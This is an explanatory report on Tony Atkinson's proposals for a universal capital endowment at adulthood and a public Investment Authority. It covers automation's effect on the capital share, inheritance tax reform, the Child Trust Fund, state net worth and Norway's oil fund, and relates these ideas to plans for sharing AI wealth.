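# Tony Atkinson's capital endowment and public wealth fund, and later plans to share AI wealth

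## Why Atkinson wanted capital shared

Tony Atkinson (1944–2017) was a British economist who studied poverty, income and wealth for some fifty years. In *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* (2015), he proposed fifteen ways to reduce inequality, mainly in Britain. Two of them concern who owns capital, meaning the companies, land, buildings and financial assets that yield profits, rent and interest. One is a capital endowment, a one-off payment to every person at adulthood. The other is a public Investment Authority, which would run a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund holding shares and property for the public. Several later plans to share the wealth that artificial intelligence may create resemble these two. They include the equity fund that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in 2021 and the 2026 proposals for public stakes in AI companies.

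Atkinson learned his approach to wealth at Cambridge from James Meade, an economist who wrote on the ownership of property. His first book, in 1969, was on poverty and social security, and he published a theoretical article on inequality in 1970. In *Social democracy and the problem of equality*, Tomlinson (2020) ranks him as the most important British theorist and policy advocate on inequality since the 1970s. Atkinson's 1972 book on wealth, *Unequal Shares*, already included a version of the endowment, a universal capital payment then attached to the state pension. He returned to the idea in *After Piketty?* (Atkinson, 2014), where he started from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* and asked what governments could do.

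The fifteen proposals go well beyond capital and include guaranteed public employment at the minimum wage, a top income tax rate of 65 per cent, a higher child benefit and a policy of steering technology towards employing people. This report concerns numbers 6 and 7 in *The 15 Proposals from Tony Atkinson's 'Inequality – What can be done?'*. Number 6 reads in full: "There should be a capital endowment (minimum inheritance) paid to all at adulthood." Number 7 would create the Investment Authority to build up the state's net worth, which is everything it owns minus everything it owes.

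### The capital share and the robots

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets. The rest, wages and benefits, is the labour share. A rising capital share widens inequality only because ownership is concentrated. Suppose the richest 1 per cent of people receive 7 per cent of all wages and 20 per cent of all capital income. If capital's share of national income is 30 per cent, they get 10.9 per cent of the total. If it rises to 40 per cent, they get 12.2 per cent. If everyone owned an equal slice of the capital, the same rise would reduce the top group's share from 5.2 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

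In the standard growth model, associated with Robert Solow, output depends on capital and labour. As capital accumulates, each worker produces more and wages rise, while the return on each unit of capital falls. Whether capital's share of income rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use capital in place of labour. At an elasticity of 1, the return falls just enough to leave the share unchanged. Piketty attributed the recent rise in capital's share to an elasticity above 1.

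Atkinson added a second mechanism, which he took from Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Summers (2014), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, suggested that capital now has two uses: it can help workers, as it always has, or it can do their jobs. In Atkinson's notation, output is

F(K1, AL + BK2)

where K1 is ordinary capital, K2 is capital in the form of robots, and L is the number of workers. A is the amount of work one worker does and B the amount one unit of robot capital does. Since AL and BK2 simply add up, one worker is worth A/B units of robot capital.

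A firm pays a worker the wage, w, and would pay A/B times the rate of return, r, for the robots that could replace the worker. While w/r is below A/B, workers are cheaper, so firms use no robots and the economy grows as in Solow's model. That growth raises wages and lowers the return until w/r reaches A/B. The ratio can't rise further, because firms would switch to robots if workers became relatively more expensive.

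If production also has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output, the wage itself stops rising. Robots and ordinary capital must earn the same return, or firms would move money from one to the other. That condition fixes the ratio of ordinary capital to the total work done by people and robots. Firms divide new capital between the two in a way that keeps this ratio, so the wage, w, and the return on capital, r, stay the same.

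The ratio of labour's income to capital's income is then (A/B)/(K/L), where K is all capital. Take A/B = 10, assume that robots are already worth using when capital per worker is 5, and count everything in units of the return on one unit of capital:

| Capital per worker | Wage | Capital income per worker | Output per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1/2 |
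| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 1/3 |

Output per worker doubles between the first row and the last, but the wage stays the same, so the whole gain goes to the owners of capital. This holds for any elasticity of substitution in F, which is why Atkinson thought the model captured both the rising capital share and the fact that growth was not reaching wage-earners.

Summers was more pessimistic and expected wages to fall. The two accounts are compatible, because Summers was considering the moment when machines that can replace workers arrive, while Atkinson followed the growth that comes afterwards. When the machines arrive, some ordinary capital turns into robots, leaving less to help each worker. In Atkinson's version too, better robots (a higher B) would lower the wage.

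Neither man offered this as an estimate, and Summers hesitated even to call it a model, but it shows where the argument for sharing capital comes from. If growth stops raising wages, higher productivity alone will not help people who live on wages, and they will need some claim on the return to capital. Atkinson (2015) wrote in *Can we reduce income inequality in OECD countries?* that "it then becomes crucial who owns the robots."

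### Three responses

Atkinson listed three ways to counter a rising capital share: taxing capital, capital income or inheritances; helping small savers build up wealth; and raising the state's net worth, so that more of the capital share goes to society as a whole.

The case for the first two rests on Meade's reasoning that a fortune grows at roughly the rate of return multiplied by the fraction of that return the owner saves. Someone who earns 5 per cent and saves four-fifths of it gets richer by 4 per cent a year. A small saver whose account pays 1 per cent cannot match that even by saving all the interest. Taxes on capital slow the growth of large fortunes, while better returns for small savers help their wealth grow faster. Atkinson thought the gap between large and small savers' returns was as important as Piketty's gap between the rate of return and the rate of economic growth. In the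 United States in 2013, the real return on shares exceeded the real interest rate by more than 3 percentage points.

A capital endowment goes further, since it gives a starting sum to people who have nothing to save from. Atkinson was troubled by the unequal distribution of inheritance rather than by inheritance itself, which is often viewed with suspicion. He wrote that if everyone inherited the same amount, many of the worries would disappear.

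The third response is the only one that none of the twelve proposals in Atkinson's 2014 paper would have carried out. He said only that the state could raise its net worth by running budget surpluses, and that higher taxes should pay for them. He proposed the Investment Authority a year later, in his book.

### The postwar record

Atkinson based his optimism on history. He measured income inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is half the average income gap between two people picked at random, divided by mean income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 100 per cent if one person has it all. At 35 per cent, the average gap is 70 per cent of mean income. He considered a change of 3 points large because, by his arithmetic, a government would have to raise the income tax rate by about 5 points to achieve it.

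Atkinson reported that between 1945 and 1979 the Gini coefficient fell by 5 to 10 points in France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, a large drop by that standard. He attributed it to a growing welfare state paid for by progressive taxes, narrower pay differences, and a more equal spread of capital income.

The third was that labour's share of national income was rising, in 16 of the 17 countries that one study covered for 1948 to 1963, and that wealth was becoming more widely spread. From 1945 to the late 1970s the richest 1 per cent's share of personal wealth fell from 38 to 17 per cent in Sweden, from 33 to 22 per cent in France and from 39 to 26 per cent in Denmark. In Britain it fell by some 20 points. The decline then stopped, and between the early 1980s and the 2000s the top share rose by about 2 points in France and Britain and 1 point in Sweden.

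These figures show that wealth can become much less concentrated within a generation in a rich market economy. They offer weaker support for Atkinson's particular remedies, because taxes, welfare, wages and wealth all moved in the same direction at once, and the effect of wealth alone is hard to isolate. In Britain, Atkinson traced much of the change to the spread of home ownership, which is neither a grant to young adults nor a public fund.

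### Housing, households and the newest figures

The most serious challenge to the premise also involves home ownership. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2015) studied the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, from 1948 to 2010. He used net capital shares, which subtract depreciation, the value equipment loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. An industry that runs on short-lived software may have a high gross capital share, but much of that income goes to replacing the software, so its owners can't spend it on themselves.

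On the net measure, housing accounts for the entire long-run rise. Its contribution rose from roughly 3 per cent of income to 9, while that of the rest of the private sector fell from 23 to 20. Outside housing, the recent rise only reversed an earlier fall. For the United States, Rognlie attributed most of both the fall and the rise to markups, the margin by which firms' prices exceed their costs. He found that the accumulation of equipment and buildings could not explain the recent rise.

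This counts against the robot model as an account of the twentieth century. Once robots are in use in that model, workers and capital are perfect substitutes at the margin, but Rognlie argues that even the much milder substitution Piketty's argument needed is at odds with most of the evidence. Rognlie also concluded that concern about inequality should shift from the split between capital and labour to other matters, such as the spread of wages, because capital's net share outside housing has changed little over the long run. He thought housing fits poorly into a story of labour against capital because its ownership is relatively broad.

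Atkinson attributed around half of the rise in Britain's personal wealth, from 3 times national income in the 1970s to over 5 times, to owner-occupied housing. He wanted to deal with homes separately, by reforming council tax, but pointed out that this left the other half of the increase. He also looked beyond accumulation, listing workers' weaker bargaining power among the causes, and wanted policy to reduce firms' market power. Even if higher markups raised profits, a share in a company is still a claim on those profits. Rognlie's findings make the matter look less urgent, but they do not refute the case for spreading ownership, which does not depend on a rising capital share. In the made-up example above, the rise in the capital share adds 1.3 points to the top group's share of income, while equal ownership would reduce that group's share by more than 5.

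Atkinson raised a second difficulty himself, in an endnote. A higher labour share does not necessarily reduce inequality between households. The extra pay may go to people who already earn a lot, or to households with two good salaries, and taxes and benefits also affect what households end up with. Companies keep some of their profits and governments tax some, so not all profits reach households in the year they are made. Atkinson's own figures for Britain in 1993, which Tomlinson cites, put capital at only 11 per cent of household income, against 73 per cent from work and 14 per cent from social security.

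Since Atkinson's death, the American figures have moved sharply in the direction he feared. Labour's share of output in US business outside farming was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the preceding year, output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent while real hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent. This is close to the pattern in the table above, though one year is weak evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that a broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell from 58 per cent in 1980 to 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 49.6 per cent, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

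Housing is part of this too. According to ITIF, a technology policy think tank, rental income (including the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves in the national accounts) grew by 92 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent. ITIF blames too little housebuilding. But corporate profits also rose, from 6 per cent of income in 1980 to nearly 12 per cent in 2025, which housing cannot explain. Neither US measure subtracts depreciation, so Rognlie's caution about short-lived equipment applies to both.

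AI has probably caused little of the fall in labour's share so far. The decline began in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr described in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed in *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), says the productivity gains behind the record profit margins largely predate the AI boom. He sees AI as concentrating gains in fewer firms, and sees no reason for labour's share to stop falling at 50 per cent. The figures are therefore poor evidence that AI has already done what the robots do in Atkinson's model, but any such effect would start from a labour share that is already at a record low.

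In his 2015 lecture at the London School of Economics, *Inequality: what can be done?*, Atkinson said that the "tax and transfer elements" of his programme, such as the higher income tax rates and child benefit, would cut the Gini coefficient and the poverty rate by 4 percentage points each. That is a large change by his own standard, though less than half of the 10 points by which Britain's Gini coefficient rose between 1978 and 1990. The estimate does not cover the capital endowment or the Investment Authority, which the lecture slides list separately under capital and wealth, so it is no evidence that either would work.

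## The capital endowment: a minimum inheritance for every adult

Atkinson's sixth proposal would give every young person in Britain a sum of capital on reaching adulthood. His essay *How to spread wealth practical policies* (2015) set the age at 18. His book lists the grant and the reform of inheritance tax as separate proposals, but in a Stockholm lecture, Atkinson (2015) proposed paying for the grant with a tax on transfers of wealth. According to Piketty's (2015) review of the book, *A Practical Vision of a More Equal Society*, Atkinson estimated that Britain's existing inheritance tax could fund slightly more than £5,000 for each recipient, and a reformed tax about £10,000.

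The proposal's wording does not limit how people may use the money. The Royal Society of Arts (RSA, 2015) described the £10,000 as something to put to "some useful purpose", but that phrase expresses a hope more than a requirement.

### From Paine to Atkinson

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), the English-born radical Thomas Paine proposed a similar payment of £15 to everyone at 21, from a national fund financed by a tax on inheritances. He thought private ownership of land had deprived people of their share of what once belonged to everyone, and he called the £15 "a compensation in part" for that loss. Atkinson kept Paine's mechanism but did not rely on his history of land, because he thought it was enough justification that some people inherit a great deal and others nothing.

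Atkinson's 1972 version, tied to the state pension, would have paid people at the end of their working lives. By 2014 he wanted to pay the endowment at adulthood "or at a later date", to phase it in, and to give more to people born later. For example, if the endowment started at £1,000 for people born in 2000 and rose by £1,000 with each year of birth, someone born in 2004 would get £5,000 and someone born in 2009 would get £10,000.

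Atkinson's reason was fairness between generations. He no longer thought Britain could count on rising living standards to make people born later richer. If it could, a grant that favoured them would be hard to defend. Between 2008 and 2013, the median earnings of full-time workers aged 60 and over fell by 2 per cent after inflation, while those of workers aged 22 to 29 fell by over 10 per cent.

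Later figures from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economic research institute, support what Atkinson said about earnings. People born in the 1940s earned about 30 per cent more over their working lives than people born in the 1930s. Those born in the 1980s started work on lower average pay than the generation before them.

Younger generations will, however, inherit more. The IFS expects inheritances to equal 16 per cent of lifetime income for people born in the 1980s, against 9 per cent for those born in the 1960s. Among those born in the 1980s, the figure is almost 30 per cent for the fifth with the wealthiest parents and under 5 per cent for the fifth with the least wealthy. Year of birth is therefore a crude guide to who needs the grant. It works best for people whose parents have little to leave, since they face their generation's weaker earnings without its larger inheritances.

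### Taxing the heir instead of the estate

Britain's inheritance tax applies to a dead person's estate, which is everything they owned minus their debts. The rate is 40 per cent on the value above £325,000, and the bill is the same however many people inherit. Extra allowances for spouses and for homes left to children let many couples pass on £1 million tax-free.

Atkinson wanted to replace inheritance tax with a lifetime capital receipts tax. It would count all the gifts and inheritances a person had ever received, apart from small yearly gifts, and the rate would rise with the total. He named John Stuart Mill and Lord Randolph Churchill, a Victorian Conservative chancellor, as earlier supporters of the idea.

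A schedule that New Statesman (2001) published shows how such a tax works. The first £80,000 that a person receives is tax-free. The rate is then 20 per cent up to £160,000, 30 per cent up to £240,000 and 40 per cent above that. Suppose someone leaves £1 million, none of the extra allowances apply, and the heirs have received nothing before:

| Number of heirs | Share of each, before tax | Total under the present estate tax | Total under the receipts tax |
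|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000,000 | £270,000 | £344,000 |
| 2 | £500,000 | £270,000 | £288,000 |
| 5 | £200,000 | £270,000 | £140,000 |
| 10 | £100,000 | £270,000 | £40,000 |

With ten heirs, each pays £4,000. If one of them had already received £240,000 from other people, that heir would pay £40,000 on the same £100,000. A donor can therefore reduce the tax by dividing a fortune and by choosing people who have received little before. Atkinson thought this would reduce inequality between men and women and between generations. His own tax would have had a higher top rate of 65 per cent, the same as the top rate he proposed for income tax. In 2014 he had also considered counting inheritances as income, with some averaging so that one large receipt would not push an heir into the top band for a single year.

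As the table shows, the more the tax persuades people to spread their wealth, the less it raises for the endowment. The New Statesman article estimated that a receipts tax would raise £2.5 billion a year more than the inheritance tax of the time. *Fair dues*, from the left-leaning Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), described the effect on revenue as uncertain and predicted higher collection costs. It also found that one version, from the Fabian Society, would probably raise slightly less than inheritance tax and could be less progressive. Ireland has run a comparable tax, and the New Statesman article cited its experience as a sign that the costs and evasion would be bearable.

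Some critics object to any tax on inheritance. In *A Taxing Inheritance*, a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, Meakin (2026) calls the present tax arbitrary, complex and harmful to saving, but finds it hard to rank abolition above other tax cuts. Meakin notes that 18 of the 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, do not tax what parents leave to adult children. Heirs to a farm or family firm that works only as a whole may have to sell it to pay the tax. A receipts tax could add to this problem by rewarding the owner for splitting up the business.

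The tax is also unpopular. In a poll the IFS cites, only 20 per cent of people called it fair. Piketty thought the endowment might help, because if the government tied each young adult's grant to the rates on large estates, voters could see the tax as the source of an "inheritance for all".

### What it would cost

Atkinson's figure of "slightly more than £5,000" for each 18-year-old looks right. *Passing on* (2018), from the Resolution Foundation, a think tank on living standards, put yearly inheritances and gifts at £127 billion and the effective tax rate on them at 3.5 per cent, which implies revenue of about £4.4 billion. The Office for National Statistics counted 717,252 18-year-olds in the UK in 2020, according to agediscrimination.info's *How many 18 years old in the UK?*, so the revenue would give each of them about £6,200. Revenue was lower when Atkinson was writing.

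There are more 18-year-olds now. UCAS (2025), the university admissions service, reported that 323,360 applicants made up 40.6 per cent of the age group, which implies about 796,000 people. The Independent (2025) reported growth of 4.5 per cent for the following year's entry, which brings the number to roughly 832,000. A grant of £5,000 would then cost £4.2 billion a year, and one of £10,000 would cost £8.3 billion.

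Inheritance tax raised £8.5 billion in the financial year 2025–26, according to City AM's *Inheritance tax receipts soar to all-time high* (2026). That is about £10,200 for each 18-year-old. The existing tax now raises enough to pay the sum that Atkinson thought would require reform. Receipts are still growing. Actuarial Post's *Inheritance Tax receipts keep climbing* (2026) gives £5.54 billion for April to October 2026, 6.5 per cent more than a year earlier. Money Age's *IHT receipts reach record £8.5bn in 2025/26* (2026) reports an official forecast of £14.5 billion by 2030–31, which would be about £17,400 for each 18-year-old if their number stays the same.

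British prices have risen by around 40 per cent since 2015, so a grant worth as much as Atkinson's £10,000 would now have to be nearer £14,000, at a total cost of £11.7 billion. The government also already spends the revenue, so if it gave all of it to 18-year-olds, it would have to raise £8.5 billion elsewhere or cut other spending.

The grant is small compared with the wealth people inherit each year. In 2023 the IFS calculated that dividing one year's inheritances, excluding those between spouses, equally among everyone aged 25 would give each person about £120,000. No tax could raise that much, because it would have to take every inheritance without anyone avoiding it by giving wealth away early, spending it or moving it abroad. But £10,000 is a twelfth of that sum, so an average tax of about 8 per cent on those inheritances would pay for the grant if the age groups were of similar size.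 A University of Oxford politics blog describes a proposal that, in 2000, needed about 25 per cent of inheritances and lifetime gifts to fund £10,000 at 18. The two calculations cover slightly different transfers, but much of the difference arises because inherited wealth has grown while advocates have kept the grant at £10,000 for a generation.

### The Child Trust Fund

Britain has tried a small version of the idea. The Labour government announced the Child Trust Fund in 2003 and backdated it to children born from September 2002. According to Le Grand's *A Springboard for New Citizens*, the government gave each newborn a £250 voucher, or £500 if the family had a low income or the child had a disability, and planned a second payment of the same size at age seven. Relatives could add up to £100 a month, and the growth was tax-free. Nobody could withdraw the money until the child turned 18.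 The young adult then owned it and could use it for anything, according to LSE's *Springboard or Lifebelt*.

Parents opened three-quarters of the accounts and the state opened the rest, so every eligible child had one. Families added an average of £289 a year to each account, and by 2010 the accounts held more than £3 billion. Poorer parents especially liked the scheme, and most of them welcomed the lock on withdrawals.

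The Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition that took office in 2010 cut the payments at birth that August, stopped those at age seven, and ended the scheme in January 2011. Only children born before about August 2003 had reached seven in time for the second payment. Le Grand argues that the policy worked but few people defended it because nobody felt the loss. The losers were children not yet born, and their parents were giving up a modest sum, eighteen years away, that would never have been theirs. He concludes that a large grant at 18 would be politically safer than a small one at birth, because the loss from abolishing it would be "large, obvious and immediate".

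The first accounts matured in September 2020. Kelly, who had proposed the "baby bond" on which the government based the scheme, estimated in *The Child Trust Fund comes of age* (2020) that they held about £1,200 on average and that some 55,000 people a month would gain access until 2029. In 2024 HMRC, the tax authority, said that more than 670,000 people aged 18 to 22 had yet to claim accounts worth about £2,200 on average. It is easy to forget, or never hear about, an account that somebody else opened for you at birth. Atkinson's grant would avoid most of this problem because the state would pay adults directly.

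Kelly called the maturing accounts a chance to learn what owning assets does for people, but the scheme's effects are hard to isolate. Eligibility began with children born on 1 September 2002, which in England also divides one school year from the next, so children born just before and just after that date differ in more than their savings. Comparing children born around the scheme's closure is also difficult, because the government had already cut its deposits by then. Finding that £1,200 had an effect, or had none, would also be weak evidence about the effect of £10,000.

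### Do early assets change lives?

The main evidence for a larger effect comes from British studies that follow the same people for decades. Le Grand reports that people who owned financial assets at 23 had better employment, earnings and health at 33 and 42, even after the researchers allowed for income, class and personality. He suggests that money could do this by paying for training, a business or a deposit on a home, or by making a person feel more independent.

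Le Grand doubts that this is mere correlation, but the studies cannot rule it out. The people with assets at 23 had mostly saved the money or received it from their families. Those who saved may be unusually patient, and those who received family money may also have parents who can find them a job or give them a spare room. Statistical controls only partly capture these differences. A state grant provides only the money, so it might help people less.

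Le Grand also cites research in Bangladesh, where a transfer of assets worth about $550 enabled extremely poor people to leave poverty and stay out of it. Because the money came from outside, this is better evidence of cause and effect. But giving a first productive asset to someone with almost nothing is very different from giving £10,000 to a British 18-year-old.

### American accounts for newborns

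The United States has followed the Child Trust Fund model of making payments at birth. A July 2025 tax law created "Trump Accounts", into which the federal government deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Families can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track American share prices and generally stays there until the child is about 18, when rules like those for retirement accounts begin to apply.

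At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. A family that adds the full $5,000 every year would leave its child well over $100,000 more. The deposit is the same for everyone, but the accounts could widen the gap between children, since only families with money to spare can use most of the allowance.

State baby bonds instead concentrate on poorer children. Connecticut sets aside $3,200 for each child born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They can use the money between the ages of 18 and 30 for education, a home or a business in the state, or retirement saving. The design draws heavily on a proposal by the economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity, who wanted to narrow the wealth gap between black and white Americans. Senator Cory Booker campaigned for a national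 version in 2019.

Atkinson's endowment would go to everyone, unlike Connecticut's bonds, and richer parents could not top it up within the scheme, as they can with a Trump Account. It would also reach people who are 18 now, while a baby born in 2026 must wait until 2044 under the other two schemes.

### Is £10,000 enough?

Danny Yee, who reviewed Atkinson's book in 2015, called the endowment timid. Yee pointed out that a family able to fill a child's tax-free savings account every year would get more than £10,000 in tax relief over 18 years. The grant is also small compared with private inheritance. According to the IFS, the wealthiest fifth of parents will leave an average of £380,000 per child.

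For many people, however, £10,000 is a lot. The least wealthy fifth of parents will leave under £2,000 per child. A commission set up by the Resolution Foundation proposed a similar £10,000 grant, which would more than double the wealth of nearly two-thirds of people in their late twenties (New Statesman, 2018). Timing matters too, because most heirs inherit in their late fifties or early sixties, long after the big decisions about education, work and housing.

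Others have proposed much larger grants. In 1999 the American legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed $80,000 at 21 for everyone with a high school diploma and no criminal record. Piketty later proposed €120,000 for every French citizen at 25. Both plans rely on a tax on wealth, because inheritance tax would raise far too little. In Britain, giving £100,000, roughly Piketty's sum in sterling, to 832,000 people would cost about £83 billion a year, nearly ten times what inheritance tax raises. A grant on that scale would change who owns the country's capital. A £10,000 endowment would mainly help people at the start of adult life, and any reduction in large fortunes would come from the tax that funds it.

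### Would people waste it?

An 18-year-old may spend the money on a holiday or give it to relatives who are in debt. Le Grand replies that people treat large sums more carefully than small ones. He calls this the Doolittle effect, after the dustman in Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who refuses £10 because so much money would make him prudent. The idea is plausible, but a character in a play is weak evidence for a policy costing £8 billion a year. Le Grand would also add lessons in managing money and present the grant at a public ceremony.

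The Resolution Foundation's commission would have restricted its grant to housing, training, a pension or starting a business. IPPR's *Give £10,000 universal minimum inheritance to all 25-year-olds* proposed paying the money from a public fund and letting people spend it on anything, but only once they were older. Waiting is probably the better safeguard, because rules need officials to enforce them and restrict spending less than they seem to. Someone who was going to pay for a course anyway can use the grant for the fees and spend their own money on a holiday.

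Ryan Bourne, an economist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that a similar plan would compensate young people for their misfortune without dealing with its causes. If the cause is a shortage of homes, the endowment by itself would not add any. Grants used for deposits could push up prices, and the money could end up with sellers. Atkinson's programme did address other causes, including low pay and weak bargaining power.

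### Services or a regular income instead

Piketty also had reservations in 2015. He generally preferred to guarantee everyone access to basic goods such as education, health and culture. His later proposal of a €120,000 grant suggests he came to see more value in grants, at least large ones.

Public spending on young adults already favours some of them, which partly answers his earlier view. The Social Market Foundation, another British think tank, argues that support for students gives them time to think about what they want from life, and that everyone else deserves the same. Roughly three-fifths of British 18-year-olds had not applied to university by the January 2025 deadline. A cash grant would reach them, unlike more money for universities. But the argument is weaker against services that everybody uses, such as health care, and nobody has shown that spending £8 billion on grants does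 more good than spending it on hospitals or schools.

The closest alternative to a capital grant is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Le Grand regards the two as versions of one policy, because a person can invest a lump sum to get an income or use a steady income to repay a loan. Britain has about 55 million adults, so the £8.3 billion a year needed to give each 18-year-old £10,000 would give every adult about £150 a year. Few people would notice £150, and no bank is likely to lend an 18-year-old £10,000 against that income. The lump sum is therefore better for anyone who wants to train or start a business, though the small income is worth more to someone who spends the grant at 19 and falls ill at 40.

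Atkinson proposed both a capital endowment and a "participation income" for people who work, study, care for others or volunteer. RSA's *Everyone an inheritor* (2015) explains why a basic income and a capital grant need not compete for the same money. Taxes on income would pay for the basic income, which reduces income inequality, and taxes on wealth would pay for the grant, which reduces wealth inequality. In a talk reported by the Basic Income Earth Network, Atkinson said that a minimum inheritance would give everyone the security that heirs have, but £10,000 would provide only a little of that security.

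## The Investment Authority and the net worth of the state

The capital endowment would give capital to individuals, while Atkinson's seventh proposal would have the state hold some itself. An Investment Authority would run a sovereign wealth fund that bought shares and property to raise the state's net worth. Atkinson (2015), in *How to Spread the Wealth*, explained that the state would buy minority stakes and never take control of a company, so this would not amount to nationalisation. The income would pay for part of public spending, so people would benefit through services or lower taxes rather than a citizen's dividend, a regular equal payment to everyone.

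Atkinson wanted the fund to own shares in firms that gain from automation. If the state owned a tenth of all capital and capital's share of national income rose from 30 to 40 per cent, the state's income from that capital would rise from 3 to 4 per cent of national income. He also thought the public had a claim on these profits because the state had paid for much of the technology's development.

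### Meade's case for public ownership

Atkinson's teacher James Meade had argued for public ownership half a century earlier, also with automation in mind. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, Meade (1964) feared that machines would raise output per worker while lowering the wage at which it was profitable to employ people. Forcing wages up would reduce employment, but leaving them low would give most of the output to a few owners. He proposed letting wages settle at the efficient level and changing who received the profits. Citizens could own property in roughly equal amounts, or the state could own it and pay everyone an equal "social dividend".

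Meade saw one clear advantage in state ownership. A society without very rich people may save too little, so its government has to save as well. If citizens own everything, the government must raise taxes to save, which may discourage work. A state that already receives the profits can reinvest some of them instead.

He also distinguished managing property from owning it free of debt. By his estimate, Britain's land, buildings, machinery and stocks of goods were worth £50 billion. Public bodies managed £21 billion of this, or 42 per cent, but they owed £28 billion. The state's net share was therefore (21 − 28)/50, or −14 per cent, and private wealth, at £57 billion, exceeded the value of all the property in the country. Atkinson's fund would reverse the state's position, which was to control a great deal of property but receive no net income from owning it. Meade would probably have approved,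 since *James Meade, public ownership, and the idea of a citizens' trust* (O'Neill and White, 2019) describes him as sceptical of the state running particular firms.

Meade did not want the state to own everything, because property gives people security and independence. Someone with £1,000 a year and £10,000 in the bank is better off than someone with only the £1,000 a year. But when private wealth consists of government debt, the government has to tax people to pay the interest. If it gave every citizen £1 million of its bonds, it would have to tax away almost everything they earned. Meade thought the best balance lay somewhere between these extremes. He admitted that he could not say where, but he was fairly sure that the British state owned too little.

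### How state net worth changes

A few simple transactions show why Atkinson wanted governments to watch their net worth and not only their debt:

| What the state does | Assets | Debt | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells an asset worth £100 for £80 and repays debt | −£100 | −£80 | −£20 |
| Sells it for £100 and cuts taxes | −£100 | 0 | −£100 |
| Borrows £100 and buys shares | +£100 | +£100 | 0 |
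| Raises £100 in tax and buys shares | +£100 | 0 | +£100 |
| Raises £100 in tax and repays debt | 0 | −£100 | +£100 |

The first sale leaves the state £20 poorer and the buyer £20 richer, although it looks like an £80 improvement if only the debt is counted.

Borrowing to buy shares does not change the state's net worth at first. Suppose the state borrows £100 billion at 4 per cent. After a year's interest, its net worth is £2 billion higher if the shares have returned 6 per cent, and £24 billion lower if they have lost 20 per cent.

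Buying the same shares with tax revenue immediately raises the state's net worth by £100 billion, but leaves taxpayers with £100 billion less. If they would have saved the money, the purchase only moves wealth from private to public ownership. If they would have spent it, the country as a whole ends up with more capital. Meade accepted either result because he wanted to change who owned property, and he proposed paying for the shares with a yearly tax on large fortunes.

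This is why Atkinson said in 2014 that only budget surpluses, funded by higher taxes, could raise the state's net worth. He slightly overstated the point, because net worth also rises when the state's investments earn more than the interest on its debt, or when its land and buildings go up in price. A government can also run a deficit without becoming poorer, for example by borrowing £1 billion to build houses worth £1 billion.

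### Privatisation and council houses

Atkinson's *Wealth and inheritance in Britain from 1896 to the present* (2018), published after his death, traces the British state's net worth from 1957. In that year the state's debts exceeded its assets by about half a year's national income. By 1979 its assets exceeded its debts by 1.3 times national income, but over the next thirty years that surplus disappeared. His 2015 article gives a lower peak, about three-quarters of national income in 1979, and puts net worth close to zero as early as 1997. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but in both accounts it began in 1979, when Margaret Thatcher's government took office.

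Her government sold nationalised companies and gave council tenants the right to buy their homes. The share of houses in personal ownership had fallen from 82 per cent in 1951 to 69 per cent in 1981, as councils built more, and it recovered to 77 per cent by 1991. Tenants bought at a discount, as in the first row of the table, although a house with a secure tenant on a low rent was worth less to the council than an empty one. Atkinson said in 2012 that the proceeds of privatisation had largely paid for tax cuts, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Anthony Atkinson on the public debt and intergenerational equity* (2014). This is the case in the second row, where the state loses the asset's whole value even if it gets a fair price.

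Much of what looked like new private wealth had belonged to the state before these sales, or to companies. Britain's total wealth was just over six times national income in 1979 and about the same in 2010, although personal wealth had risen sharply relative to income. By Atkinson's figures, the fall in the state's net worth equalled about half of that rise, and a fall in companies' net worth, which accompanied rising share prices, equalled roughly the other half.

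The rise before 1979 fits Atkinson's argument less well. Councils built many houses, and inflation pushed up the price of public land and buildings while the state's debt stayed fixed in pounds. The state became richer partly at the expense of people who had lent it money, and without the sustained surpluses that Atkinson later called for.

Britain's position has since worsened. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) put public net wealth at −20 per cent of the economy, down from +40 per cent in 1970. The New Statesman reported an International Monetary Fund comparison of 31 countries in which only Portugal had a weaker public balance sheet than Britain. The magazine blamed the bank rescues of the financial crisis as well as privatisation. Other governments have also become poorer, and the public share of wealth is close to zero or negative across rich countries, according to the World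 Inequality Lab.

### North Sea oil and Norway's fund

The loss of public wealth is harder to see with oil, because public balance sheets usually leave out oil still in the ground. A government that sells its oil and spends the money therefore appears no poorer. Verso's *Rethinking wealth* puts Britain's revenue from North Sea oil at about £200 billion and says the government spent it on current consumption. The article also counts sales of public land worth about £400 billion and council housing worth about £100 billion as missed chances to start a fund.

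Norway saved its oil money in a fund that was worth 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, according to *The investments* (2026), a report by Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund. That is about 4 million kroner, or roughly £300,000, for each Norwegian. Shares made up 72 per cent of the fund and bonds 26 per cent, with the rest in property and renewable energy. In the first half of 2026 the fund gained 1,753 billion kroner on its investments and received only 89 billion in new money from the state.

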